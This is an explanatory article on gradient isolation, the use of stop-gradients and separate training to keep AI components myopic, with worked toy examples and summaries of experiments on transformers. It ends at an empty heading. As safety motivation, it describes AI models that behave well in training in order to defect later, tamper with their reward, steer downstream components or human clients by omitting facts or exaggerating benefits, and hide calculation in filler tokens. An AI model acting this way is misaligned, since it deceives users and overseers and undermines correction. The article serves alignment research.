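# Gradient isolation: keeping AI components short-sighted when they are deployed together

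## What is a myopic component, and how does joint training undo it?

Gradient isolation is a family of methods for training AI systems with several learned parts. It is meant to keep each part working on its own short task by preventing the system's final results from being used to adjust the parts that act earlier. For example, a customer-service system might use one language model to summarise incoming letters and another to draft replies from the summaries. A developer could train both on whether customers end up satisfied. The summariser might then learn to write better summaries, but it might also learn to leave out facts that tend to lead to unpopular replies, since that raises satisfaction too. The developer could not tell which had happened from the satisfaction score alone. A developer who isolates the summariser trains it only on the quality of its summaries.

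### Components and training signals

A *component* is a learned part of a larger AI system that takes an input and gives an output, and that engineers can train or freeze separately. The *interface* between two components is the point where one component's output becomes the other's input. That output can be text, numbers, or activations, which are the internal values that a neural network passes from layer to layer. Because the summariser's output goes to the drafting model, the summariser is *upstream* and the drafting model is *downstream*.

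A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is. Training lowers it by changing the component's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each parameter, the *gradient* gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The training procedure moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

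Many useful scores cannot be differentiated. For example, no derivative connects the words of a summary to a complaint that a customer makes two weeks later. Reinforcement learning can train a component on such scores. The component produces outputs with some randomness, a person or a program gives each one a reward, and the training procedure makes the better-rewarded outputs more probable. When a reward arrives after a long series of outputs, the procedure also needs a way to determine which of them led to it. *Credit assignment* is the rule that divides a training signal among the parts and steps that produced a result, and gradient isolation is essentially a choice of that rule.

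A *myopic component* is trained only for its own immediate objective, with no reward for its effects on later components or later results.

### Three things people mean by myopia

The word covers at least three properties, and they come apart.

*Cognitive myopia* means not thinking about the future at all. A chess program is cognitively myopic if it always takes the most valuable piece on offer without considering the opponent's reply. Hardly anyone wants this in a capable system, and an immediate objective does not produce it. A language model that learns to predict the next move in records of chess games has an immediate objective, but working out what a strong player is planning several moves ahead helps it predict that player's next move.

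*Value myopia* means placing no value on future results. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on using short-sighted agents for safety, gives a toy test for it. An agent can press a button that gains it 1 point of reward in the present episode (one run of the task) but loses it 10 points in the next. An agent that values only the present episode presses the button, even if it knows about the later loss.

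*Consequence-blindness* means choosing an output without regard to its effects. Suppose a bank's depositors consult a forecasting system about whether the bank will fail. A confident forecast of failure could start a run that makes the forecast correct. A consequence-blind forecaster estimates the answer from the evidence and ignores the possibility that its own forecast could cause a run.

Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on a fixed set of questions with known answers, tends to produce consequence-blindness. The alignment researcher Abram Demski explained why in *Partial Agency* (2019). Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. The gradient from the earlier question penalises the worse answer. The gain on the later question strengthens whatever parts of the network produced the good answer there, which need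 not be the parts that made the question easier. Parts that exploit the easier question without worsening the earlier answer get the same credit, so the manipulating parts tend to weaken. Demski calls such manipulation fragile. It is still possible, since the same parts might by chance both make the later question easier and answer it well. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection, because its credit assignment tracks usefulness across time and can reinforce the worse answer together with the later gain.

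In the discussion under that post, Wei Dai gave an example that separates value myopia from consequence-blindness. A very capable supervised model might lower its *current* loss by producing an output that triggers a flaw in the computer and overwrites the memory where the loss is stored. Such a model would place no value on any later question, but it would still be using the effects of its own output. Demski accepted that the two notions are not equivalent. Another commenter said they would be very surprised to see this behaviour in practice, arguing that learned objectives tend to be simple and close to the model's inputs, unlike a location in memory.

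Isolation designs aim at value myopia and consequence-blindness. They leave thinking alone: a summariser may reason as far ahead as a good summary requires.

### Why a short-sighted component is attractive

The usual worry about capable goal-directed systems is that even those with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and protecting their goals from alteration. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that this argument applies to goals that concern the future. A machine translation system's goal is limited to the sentence it is translating, and applying more intelligence to the sentence does not widen that goal. For a task of bounded scope and duration, pursuing long-term subgoals wastes resources and brings no net benefit, so Drexler expects optimisation to suppress this behaviour.

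The same reasoning applies to whether people can correct a system. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (2019) sought systems that let people modify them or shut them off. One danger he considered is a model that behaves well during training so that it can act on other goals later. A model that values only its present answer has no reason to do this, because it gains nothing from defecting later.

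On the podcast AXRP (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, described reward tampering as a kind of investment, in which an agent first tampers with its own reward and collects the high reward afterwards. If training optimises each action only for what makes sense at that step, the tampering step earns little and training does not reinforce it. This fails if the overseer happens to rate the tampering step highly, because training will then reinforce it.

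In a system of many components, one component may also steer another. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable could raise the agent's score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) calls this an "intervention incentive" and shows how to read such incentives off a causal diagram. Its example is the video game Pong, where a player has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it. Similarly, a summariser whose reward is customer satisfaction has a control incentive over the drafting model's reply. If the summariser is rewarded only for the accuracy of its summary, the reply does not affect its score, so it has no such incentive.

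Drexler gives the example of a system that advises a human client. If the system is scored on the result achieved in the world, it has a control incentive over the client's decision, because advice that the client ignores achieves nothing. It can then raise its score by exaggerating the benefits of following its advice. If it is instead scored on the result that would follow *if* the client took the advice, persuading the client adds nothing to the score, because the expected value of a result given an action does not depend on how probable the action is. Drexler adds that if developers compete for users, the most appealing adviser may still win over the most useful one.

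All of this concerns what training rewards, which can differ from what a trained model ends up doing. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the training may produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. One difficulty is that value myopia is compatible with any goal. For example, an agent whose immediate goal is never to press the button would appear far-sighted. The post does not expect such cases to matter much in practice.

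Myopia can fail in a stranger way when an agent values only its own episode but believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, then presumably the predecessor pressed too, so it gains 1 point from its own press and loses 10 from the predecessor's, for a total of −9. If it refrains, it gets 0. Refraining is 9 points better, even though the agent doesn't care about the future. The defensible claim for isolation is therefore that a myopic component has *less* reason to resist correction or steer its neighbours.

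### Where the idea came from

Two lines of work are relevant here, the first of them theoretical. Hubinger's August 2019 post described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question before it, and suggested implementing this as a stop-gradient, a barrier that optimisation does not pass through. In October, Abram Demski (2019) collected his posts into a sequence that grouped myopia and stop-gradients with several other phenomena as "partial agency". A full agent uses every channel through which it could affect the outcome, while a partial agent optimises through only some of them. An everyday example is changing one's beliefs to fit the world but never changing the world to fit one's beliefs. Demski also counts respect for an off-switch as partial agency.

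Demski had long assumed that attempts to engineer partial agency would fail, because an agent that uses more channels does better and some pressure would always push that way. *Partial Agency*, which is labelled "very rough intuitions", partly revises this view. Learning works by doing similar things over and over with feedback, so every learning process has some boundary beyond which it does not carry credit, and partial agency may be what learning produces by default. The same passage warns that a selection process can be indifferent to a channel while the agents it selects are not. This matters for isolated components because cutting the credit for steering removes a pressure towards steering but adds no pressure against it.

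A later post in the sequence took up credit assignment, an old problem. In the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, small rules competed and passed reward back to the rules that had activated them. Rules that contributed nothing could therefore accumulate reward by activating useful ones. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients through a neural network, assigns credit more accurately because it computes the exact slope of the final loss with respect to each parameter. That accuracy makes isolation difficult, because the credit reaches everything upstream.

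The other line of thought comes from engineering. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler described AI systems as services that perform tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources", and his report the following year built a general picture of advanced AI on that basis. A glossary entry on the forum LessWrong contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A service can still have broad knowledge. For example, a translation system can draw on history, chemistry and a good deal of knowledge about human motives and still only translate.

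### How joint training undoes it

*Joint training* adjusts all of a system's components using the system's final loss or reward. We can see its effect on a myopic component in a system small enough to solve by hand.

Component A outputs a single number, t. It has a *local objective*, meaning a loss that depends only on its own output: (t − 1)². Left to itself, A settles at t = 1, where this loss is zero. Component B receives t across the interface and multiplies it by a number k, which training can adjust but which cannot exceed 2. The task loss is (kt − 4)², so the system does its job best when B's output is 4. Joint training minimises the sum:

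total loss = (t − 1)² + (kt − 4)²

To adjust A, the training procedure computes the slope of the task loss with respect to t, which affects that loss only through B. It uses the *chain rule* of calculus to multiply the slopes along the path from t to the loss. A small change in t changes B's output by k times as much, and a small change in B's output changes the task loss at a rate of 2(kt − 4). The slope is therefore 2(kt − 4) × k, so the update to A depends on B's parameter k.

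Start with A at its own optimum, t = 1, and B at its cap, k = 2. The local loss has slope zero there. The task loss has slope 2 × (2 − 4) × 2 = −8, so raising t lowers it, and training raises t. As t grows, the local loss begins to push back. The two slopes are +1.6 and −1.6 at t = 1.8, where they cancel and A stops moving. B stays at its cap, since a larger k would still reduce the task loss. With k = 2 the trade looks like this:

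| Output t of A | Local loss (t − 1)² | Task loss (2t − 4)² | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Joint training ends at k = 2 and t = 1.8, with a total loss of 0.8. A has moved away from its own optimum because doing so improves B's final result. If t is meant to estimate a quantity whose true value is 1, A now overstates it by 80 percent, and an engineer who inspects the interface and trusts t will be wrong about that quantity.

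This involved no foresight, because A is a single adjustable number and cannot think about anything. A is therefore completely myopic in the cognitive sense, but downstream results still determine its value.

The conflict also depends on B's limit. If k could go up to 4, then t = 1 and k = 4 would bring both losses to zero, and joint training would end with A exactly where it began. With the limit, B cannot make up the remaining difference, so joint training changes A. Real components are also limited, by their size or training data, so it would be optimistic to expect the conflict to vanish in general.

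Reward-based training shifts A's output in the same way, even when no derivative crosses the interface. For example, suppose k is fixed at 2 and A tries t = 1 and t = 1.8 at random. If the reward is the negative of the total loss, the rewards are −4 and −0.8 respectively, so training makes 1.8 more probable. If the reward is the negative of A's local loss alone, the rewards are 0 and −0.64, and training moves A back to 1.

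Drexler observes that after end-to-end training, which trains a whole system jointly from raw input to final result, the parts may no longer correspond to distinct tasks. An engineer may then be unable to identify what a part does or isolate it for testing. Drexler still regards the method as powerful within focused tasks, and he expects broad systems to come from composing well-trained parts.

There is a strong incentive to train components jointly in any case. In the table, letting the final loss reach A cuts the total from 4 to 0.8. A language model that serves a translator and a keyboard corrector would presumably serve both better if it were trained to reduce their errors, but people would find the interface harder to read.

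Three designs are meant to keep A at its own task. A *stop-gradient* at the interface passes t to B unchanged, but the training software treats t as a constant when it computes gradients. In the example, this leaves A at t = 1 and the total loss at 4. In *separate training and freezing*, engineers train each component on its local objective and then fix its parameters, so it still responds to inputs but no longer learns. *Counterfactual scoring* rates an output by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different output, while holding specified downstream components fixed.

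## What does a stop-gradient at an interface block?

A stop-gradient removes one of the two terms that training would otherwise use to adjust the upstream component. To see which one, write θ for a parameter of component A. A's output t depends on θ, A's local loss L_A depends on t, and the task loss L_B depends on t only through B's output b. By the chain rule, the slope of the total loss with respect to θ is:

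(∂L_A/∂t) × (∂t/∂θ) + (∂L_B/∂b) × (∂b/∂t) × (∂t/∂θ)

Each fraction is a rate of change, so ∂b/∂t is how fast B's output changes as its input changes. The first term involves only A and A's own loss. The second term passes through B, and its middle factor depends on B's parameters. Joint training uses both terms. A stop-gradient at the interface treats t as a constant in this calculation, so the second term is zero and A's update contains only the first.

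In code, the change is one function call:

```
t = A(x)
local_loss = (t - 1)^2
b = B(stop_gradient(t))
task_loss = (b - 4)^2
adjust A and B to lower local_loss + task_loss
```

If an engineer deletes the call in the third line, this becomes joint training. The operation, called `detach` in the software library PyTorch, is an instruction to the software about which slopes to leave out. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that it is not a mathematical function, since no function can return its input unchanged and also have slope zero everywhere.

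B still learns with the stop-gradient in place, because the slope of the task loss with respect to B's own parameter k is 2(kt − 4) × t, and no part of that calculation crosses the interface. The stop-gradient blocks only the path it is placed on. If B also reads one of A's inner layers, the task loss gradient can reach A's parameters through that connection, so engineers need a second stop-gradient there.

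### What the cut costs in the example

With only the local term left, A settles at t = 1. B then has to minimise (k − 4)² on its own, so it raises k as far as its cap allows.

For a cap c between 0 and 4, the total loss is (4 − c)² with the stop-gradient and (4 − c)²/(1 + c²) under joint training.

| Cap on k | Total loss with stop-gradient | Total loss under joint training | A's output t under joint training |
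|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The performance lost to isolation therefore depends on how far the downstream component can adapt. The last column also shows that, in this example, isolation reduces performance most where A most needs protection, in the cases where joint training would have pushed it furthest from its own task.

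A real downstream component has many more parameters than B, but it cannot recover information that never crosses the interface. If a summariser leaves out the date of a complaint, no amount of training will let the drafting model put it back.

A small robotics experiment shows both a benefit and a drawback of a stop-gradient. Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, studied a network that sorts a simulated robot's observations into 64 discrete symbols. When gradients from language labels adjusted the symbol layer in the standard way, the network used only about two of the 64 symbols in four runs out of five. A stop-gradient prevented this, but left the symbols unconnected to words. Fang connected them downstream with a table counting how often each label occurred with each symbol. With 36 objects, the table alone gave 22.2% naming accuracy,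 because several objects often shared a symbol. Adding a clustering step that could split the shared symbols raised accuracy to 97.2%. Fang concludes that language gradients cannot enter a discrete symbol layer at all, which is a broad conclusion to draw from six training configurations and a scripted teacher. The rise from 22.2% to 97.2% is better evidence for the narrower point that a protected component's usefulness is limited by the components downstream of it.

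### Where training comes to rest

With a stop-gradient in place, training ends when A does best by its own loss and B does best given what A supplies. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve its own score by changing only its own choice. Such an equilibrium may not have a low total loss. With k capped at 2, moving t from 1 to 1.8 would lower the total loss, but it would raise A's local loss, which is the only loss used to train A.

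Research on forecasts that influence the events they predict has studied the same gap in more detail. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, defined two different things that a developer might want from such a model:

- A model m* is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that deploying m* produces, with those data held fixed.
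- A model m* is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate model is tested on the data that the candidate itself would produce.

When repeated retraining on fresh data converges, it converges to a stable model. Each round of retraining treats the latest data as given, as though a stop-gradient stood between the model and the world's response to it. Finding an optimal model requires anticipating that response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, compares this to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and plans for the other's reply.

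Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly enough and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable model is the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, the model is a single number m, the data respond as z = 0.75m, and the loss is m²/2 − mz. For any fixed z, the best choice is m = z, so each round of retraining shrinks m to three quarters of its previous value, and m converges to 0. But substituting the data's response into the loss gives −0.25m², which is highest at m = 0. Retraining therefore converges to the maximum loss even though each step lowers the loss on the current data. The harm from isolation can thus be far larger than the 3.2 points in the running example.

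### A forecast with several resting points

Consider again the forecast of a bank run, which a newspaper's AI now publishes as a probability p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave a formula for the probability of a run once the forecast is out:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate when f(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point*. The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the three accurate forecasts, and each is accurate only because the newspaper published it.

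Now train the forecaster on squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if not. If q is the probability of a run, the expected error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Setting q = f(p) and taking the slope with respect to p gives two terms, just as for component A:

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p) × f′(p)

Here f′(p) is the slope of f, or how strongly depositors react to a small change in the forecast. The first term moves the forecast towards the truth. The second comes from the forecast's effect on depositors and rewards forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict. At p = 0.9 the first term is zero and the second is −0.8 × 0.64, about −0.5, so a forecaster trained on both terms keeps raising p even though its forecast is already accurate.

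| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest error. The announcement raises the real probability of a run to 94.6%, so it is slightly false.

A stop-gradient in front of f(p) deletes the second term, so training only moves p towards f(p). If the forecast starts at 0.5, depositors' reactions make the probability of a run 0.476, so p falls until it reaches 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, their reactions make the probability 0.718, so p rises until it reaches 0.9. The middle fixed point, 0.6, is unstable because the smallest disturbance moves p away from it. The forecaster ends up honest in either case, but whether the bank has a 10% or a 90% chance of a run depends on where training started. The expected error is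 0.09 both times, so the score gives no reason to prefer the harmless outcome.

Treutlein and Hudson proved the general version for strictly proper scoring rules, under which an honest forecast scores best if forecasts cannot affect outcomes. The stable predictions are then exactly the fixed points, and also exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which one player chooses the forecast and the other updates beliefs about the world to match it. They see it as an advantage that people get accurate forecasts to act on and that nothing selects among the fixed points to serve a goal people may not share. They also warn that searching for a fixed point could itself influence the world in bad ways, and they consider forecasts about things the forecaster cannot influence safer still.

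Without the stop-gradient, forecasts can be substantially less accurate. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the score-maximising forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. The simulations used random linear responses, a toy setting, so this figure is weak evidence about any real market.

The result also depends on how training estimates the gradient. If it differentiates the score while holding the observed outcome fixed, the average update is the same as with the stop-gradient. If it tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well, as many reinforcement-learning methods do, the scores include the depositors' reaction and the second term returns. This is one reason isolation needs other tools when components exchange text and learn from rewards.

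A developer who wants to know in advance where training will end needs a unique fixed point. One exists if the slope of f stays below 1 everywhere, so that a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome. In the bank example, the slope at 0.6 is 1.225, which is why forecasts that start on either side of 0.6 drift apart. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) similarly proves that the effect of the starting point decays geometrically under repeated retraining if the deployed predictor influences later outcomes weakly enough. Outside data can also help. In the mathematical model of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a generative model retrained only on its own output collapses, and its initial state determines how it collapses. Mixing in a fixed reference dataset leads every run to the same end point.

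Components A and B have only one resting point because nothing B does changes A's input. In the customer-service system, however, the replies affect which letters arrive next. A stop-gradient between the summariser and the drafting model does not break this loop, because the loop runs through the customers.

### Two predictors that share an encoder

So far A and B have had separate parameters, but in real systems components often share some. Caspar Oesterheld described a small model of this case in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, by janus (2023). The task is to predict z₁ from an input x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. An encoder f turns x into an internal representation y, which two predictors, g₁ and g₂, both use because interpreting x twice would be wasteful. g₁ estimates z₁ from y, and g₂ estimates z₂ from y and the true z₁. Training on the error in z₁ updates f and g₁, and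 training on the error in z₂ updates f and g₂.

Oesterheld's example uses Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Here z₁ is the tenth, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. The model g₁ can compute such numbers, but g₂ is too small to do so. If g₁ output 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, encoded in distant decimal places, g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. Training does not produce this encoding, because it never uses the error on z₂ to adjust g₁. The extra decimals also make g₁'s own answer slightly worse, so training removes them if they ever appear. This would hold even if g₂ received g₁'s answer in place of the true z₁.

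Both errors, however, adjust the encoder f. If f has limited capacity, it gives up some accuracy on one task to gain accuracy on the other. In an extreme case, y is a single number that both predictors must repeat unchanged. If the right answers are 1 and 3, f settles at 2 and both predictions are wrong. Another commenter, David Krueger, asked whether this would happen with unlimited capacity. Oesterheld answered that it would not, and that the conflict comes entirely from the constraint. In the earlier example, that constraint was the cap on k.

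When g₂ reads the true z₁ during training, g₁'s output cannot affect the error on z₂, so sharing an encoder does not train f to manipulate g₁. If g₂ instead reads g₁'s prediction, the error on z₂ reaches f along two paths, one directly through y and one through g₁'s prediction. The second path trains f to produce representations that make g₁ do calculations useful to g₂, even though g₁ itself is still trained only on z₁. A stop-gradient on g₁'s prediction closes that path. The direct path stays open, so training f still trades one task against the other unless engineers also block the error on z₂ at y or use two encoders.

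Transformers, the standard design for language models, have this structure on a large scale. They compute internal values at every word position, and later positions read the values from earlier ones. During training, the error on a late word therefore also adjusts the early computation, which may use part of its capacity for computing values that help predict later words. janus mentions preliminary experiments, without giving figures, in which stop-gradients on these connections reduced performance more in larger models.

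### Gradient routing uses the same operation for another purpose

Several recent methods also block gradients inside a network and can be mistaken for isolation. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies gradients by a *mask*, a set of numbers that can differ from one training example to the next. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient pass, and a value of 0 acts as a stop-gradient. This lets the developer choose which examples update which parts of the network.

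In one test, a network was trained to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. The digits 0 to 4 were routed to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models with up to 5 billion parameters, adding small modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity and updating each module on texts about its own subject. Deleting a module leaves a model that performs much like one never trained on that module's texts.

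Routing is meant to put a capability where developers can find and remove it. It does not by itself remove an incentive, which is the purpose of isolation. When the model trains on a virology text, the error in its final prediction adjusts the virology modules in every layer, so an early module can still learn to serve later ones. A stop-gradient between components has the opposite limitation. It applies to all data alike, and does not limit how much virology a summariser behind it can learn.

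The two aims come closest to each other in an experiment with a simulated agent. Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to reach two kinds of square on a grid, called diamond and ghost, and routed the two behaviours to separate modules. Deleting the ghost module made the agent favour diamonds. Training had rewarded ghost-seeking throughout, and the routing only ensured that the developers knew which module to delete.

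## How much capability does blocking gradients cost inside one network?

Engineers can place stop-gradients at several points inside a language model. A stop-gradient between positions in the text keeps errors on later words from adjusting the computation at earlier words. A stop-gradient between layers makes each group of layers learn from its own loss. In most of the language experiments described below, blocking gradients raises the loss by 1 to 5 percent, but in one it raises the loss by 30 percent, and some tasks become impossible to learn. Nearly all the models are small by current standards.

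### Each position as a component

A language model predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) at every position. A mechanism called attention lets later positions read the *hidden states*, or internal values, of earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) treated the computation at each position as a component. Its local objective is to predict the next token, and its hidden states are its interface with later positions.

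Earlier hidden states clearly help with later predictions, and there are two possible reasons:

- *Pre-caching* means that the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction.
- *Breadcrumbs* are features that help later only because the features that best serve the present prediction happen to be useful again.

For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps a model predict the next word and most later words, so this feature is a breadcrumb. Counting the ingredients in case a later sentence gives their number would be pre-caching.

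Only pre-caching requires the loss at later positions to train computation at earlier ones. The full gradient is a sum over pairs of positions i ≤ j, where each term gives the effect of the computation at position i on the loss at position j. The terms with i = j train each position for its own prediction, and the terms with i < j train it for later predictions. *Myopic training* removes the terms with i < j by putting a stop-gradient on hidden states when later positions attend to them. The forward pass is unchanged, so later positions can still use information from earlier ones.

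All positions in a transformer share the same parameters, which makes it harder to define a myopic model. Write ℓᵢ for the expected loss at position i. Wu and colleagues call the parameters θ̃ myopic if

θ̃ ∈ arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The last argument of ℓᵢ stands for the parameters used at position i, and the others for those used at earlier positions. The condition holds if no other parameters would predict the present tokens better given the same past hidden states.

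The *myopia gap* is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model of any kind. In the example of components A and B with k capped at 2, it is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. This is the net effect of isolation, which lowers A's local loss by 0.64 but raises the task loss by 3.84. The gap could therefore be small even if both changes were large, as long as they nearly cancelled. In that case, ordinary training would be giving up a lot of present accuracy to prepare for later.

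To check for this, Wu and colleagues defined the *local myopia bonus* of an ordinarily trained model as the most its present predictions could improve if the past hidden states stayed fixed and the present computation no longer had to serve later positions. In the example, the bonus is 0.64, because A could return to t = 1 while B kept receiving the old value of 1.8.

They also proved that myopic training converges to a myopic model, for a suitable step size, if the summed loss meets three conditions. It must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere and has a single minimum, and smooth, meaning its slope does not change too abruptly. It must also be *forward-biased*, which roughly means that the loss depends more on the parameters' use at the present position than on their use at earlier ones. Formally, let f(x, y) be the loss with parameters x in the past and y in the present.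 The matrix of second derivatives H_yy + H_xy must be positive definite wherever x = y, and the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest must stay below a fixed bound. The losses of real transformers are not convex, so the theorem identifies the intended result of the procedure but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation should matter a great deal. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right answer is simply xₙ. If it is on, the right answer is

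sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of a position's own number never helps with that position's answer. However, a two-layer network can compute it in the first layer, so that later positions only have to collect ten already computed sines in the second. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once.

| Probability p that the switch is on | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with myopic training |
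|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

These losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic network did no better than that at p = 1.

The row for p = 0.01 shows how readily ordinary training produces pre-caching. The chance that any of the next ten positions needs a given sine is only about 10 percent in that case, but the network still learned to compute it. To confirm this, Wu and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple predictors fitted to recover a quantity from hidden states. After the first layer, the probes could recover the sine of a position's own number but not the sines of earlier numbers, as the preparation strategy predicts.

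Multiplication gave a less extreme result, with ordinary training reaching higher accuracy than myopic training. The researchers trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to multiply numbers with up to eight digits. They padded the numbers with zeros and wrote the digits in reverse order, so that 73, padded to four digits, became 3700.

Wu and colleagues then padded five-digit numbers with zeros to make them ten digits long. The zeros carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. With padding, the ordinary network became more accurate and the myopic one substantially less accurate. They suggest that the ordinary network used the padding for hidden calculation, which myopic training does not encourage, while the longer input made it harder for the myopic network to find the relevant digits. Myopic training reduced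 capability here, but it may help oversight, since calculation done on filler tokens leaves no trace in the text.

### The small gap on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages. They measured cross-entropy, the average −log(probability) of the correct token. The ordinary model reached 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, so the estimated myopia gap is 0.12. These losses mean the models typically gave the correct token probabilities of 3.8 and 3.3 percent. A model of the same design that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33, or about 0.5 percent. The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing the past, which suggests that most of what passes between positions in a model of this size is breadcrumbs.

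The local myopia bonus was smaller still. A second network that read its past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model, and only had to predict the present token, reached a loss of 3.26. Preparing for later tokens had therefore raised the ordinary model's loss on the present token by only about 0.02. At this scale, isolation loses little capability, but it is also less useful because there was little preparation to remove.

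The myopic model was slightly better near the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, and fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. The training passages were only 64 tokens long, so long-range preparation had little chance to help. The gap might be larger in models that process whole documents.

### Does the cost grow with model size?

Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They continued training each model on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, once normally and once myopically. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap in loss between the two versions widened as the models grew. The researchers concluded that pre-caching becomes "non-negligible" in the larger models.

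However, the Pythia experiments started from published checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training, because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. Continued myopic training removes the pressure to pre-cache, but it may not erase pre-caching that a model has already learned. If some of it survived, the measured gap understates how much isolation reduces capability. But larger models may have come to rely more heavily on pre-caching, and 640 million tokens may have been too few for them to adapt, in which case the gap overstates the reduction. The Pythia results therefore measure the effect of switching an existing model to myopic training, and are only indirect evidence about a model trained that way from the start.

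The earlier preliminary forum experiments, in which stop-gradients reduced performance more in larger transformers, seem to avoid this problem. The experimenters trained four ordinary and four myopic models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. The performance loss from myopia was minimal at the smallest size. The experimenters caution against treating the result as strong evidence. It agrees with the Pythia trend, which makes it somewhat more likely that the loss grows with model size, but without published figures no one can extrapolate from the result to a current frontier model.

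### What the cut removes

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied which abilities depend on the missing gradients. They gave two-layer networks ten random tokens and then had them output the token that had most often followed "A". To solve this, the first layer can mark every token that comes right after an A, and the second layer can count the marked tokens. Myopic training doesn't reward marking them, because the marks don't help predict any of the random tokens, and the myopic networks never learned the task. They argue that the same difficulty affects many computations that need two or more layers of attention in sequence.

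They also trained tiny four-layer language models on children's stories. The average loss over ten training runs was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the gap in GPT-2, a much larger model, so model size alone does not determine how much myopic training raises the loss.

The placement of the stop-gradient may explain part of the difference. Attention transforms earlier hidden states into "keys" and "values" before reading them. Wu and colleagues placed the stop-gradient before this transformation, so a later error could still train how the model reads the past. Rofin and colleagues describe a stop-gradient placed after it, so a later error cannot train the transformation as applied to earlier positions. This restricts training more than isolation requires, because reading is arguably the later component's job. The two studies also differed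 in data and length of training, and neither compared the two placements directly.

In the stories experiment, probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in models trained with and without gradient isolation, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching.

The stop-gradient also does not remove every feature that only later positions need. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned where it is useful can also appear where it is not. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*. In their toy tasks, the features that early positions did not need were weakest when the researchers both blocked the gradients and gave the early positions their own parameters.

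### How far ahead do ordinary models look?

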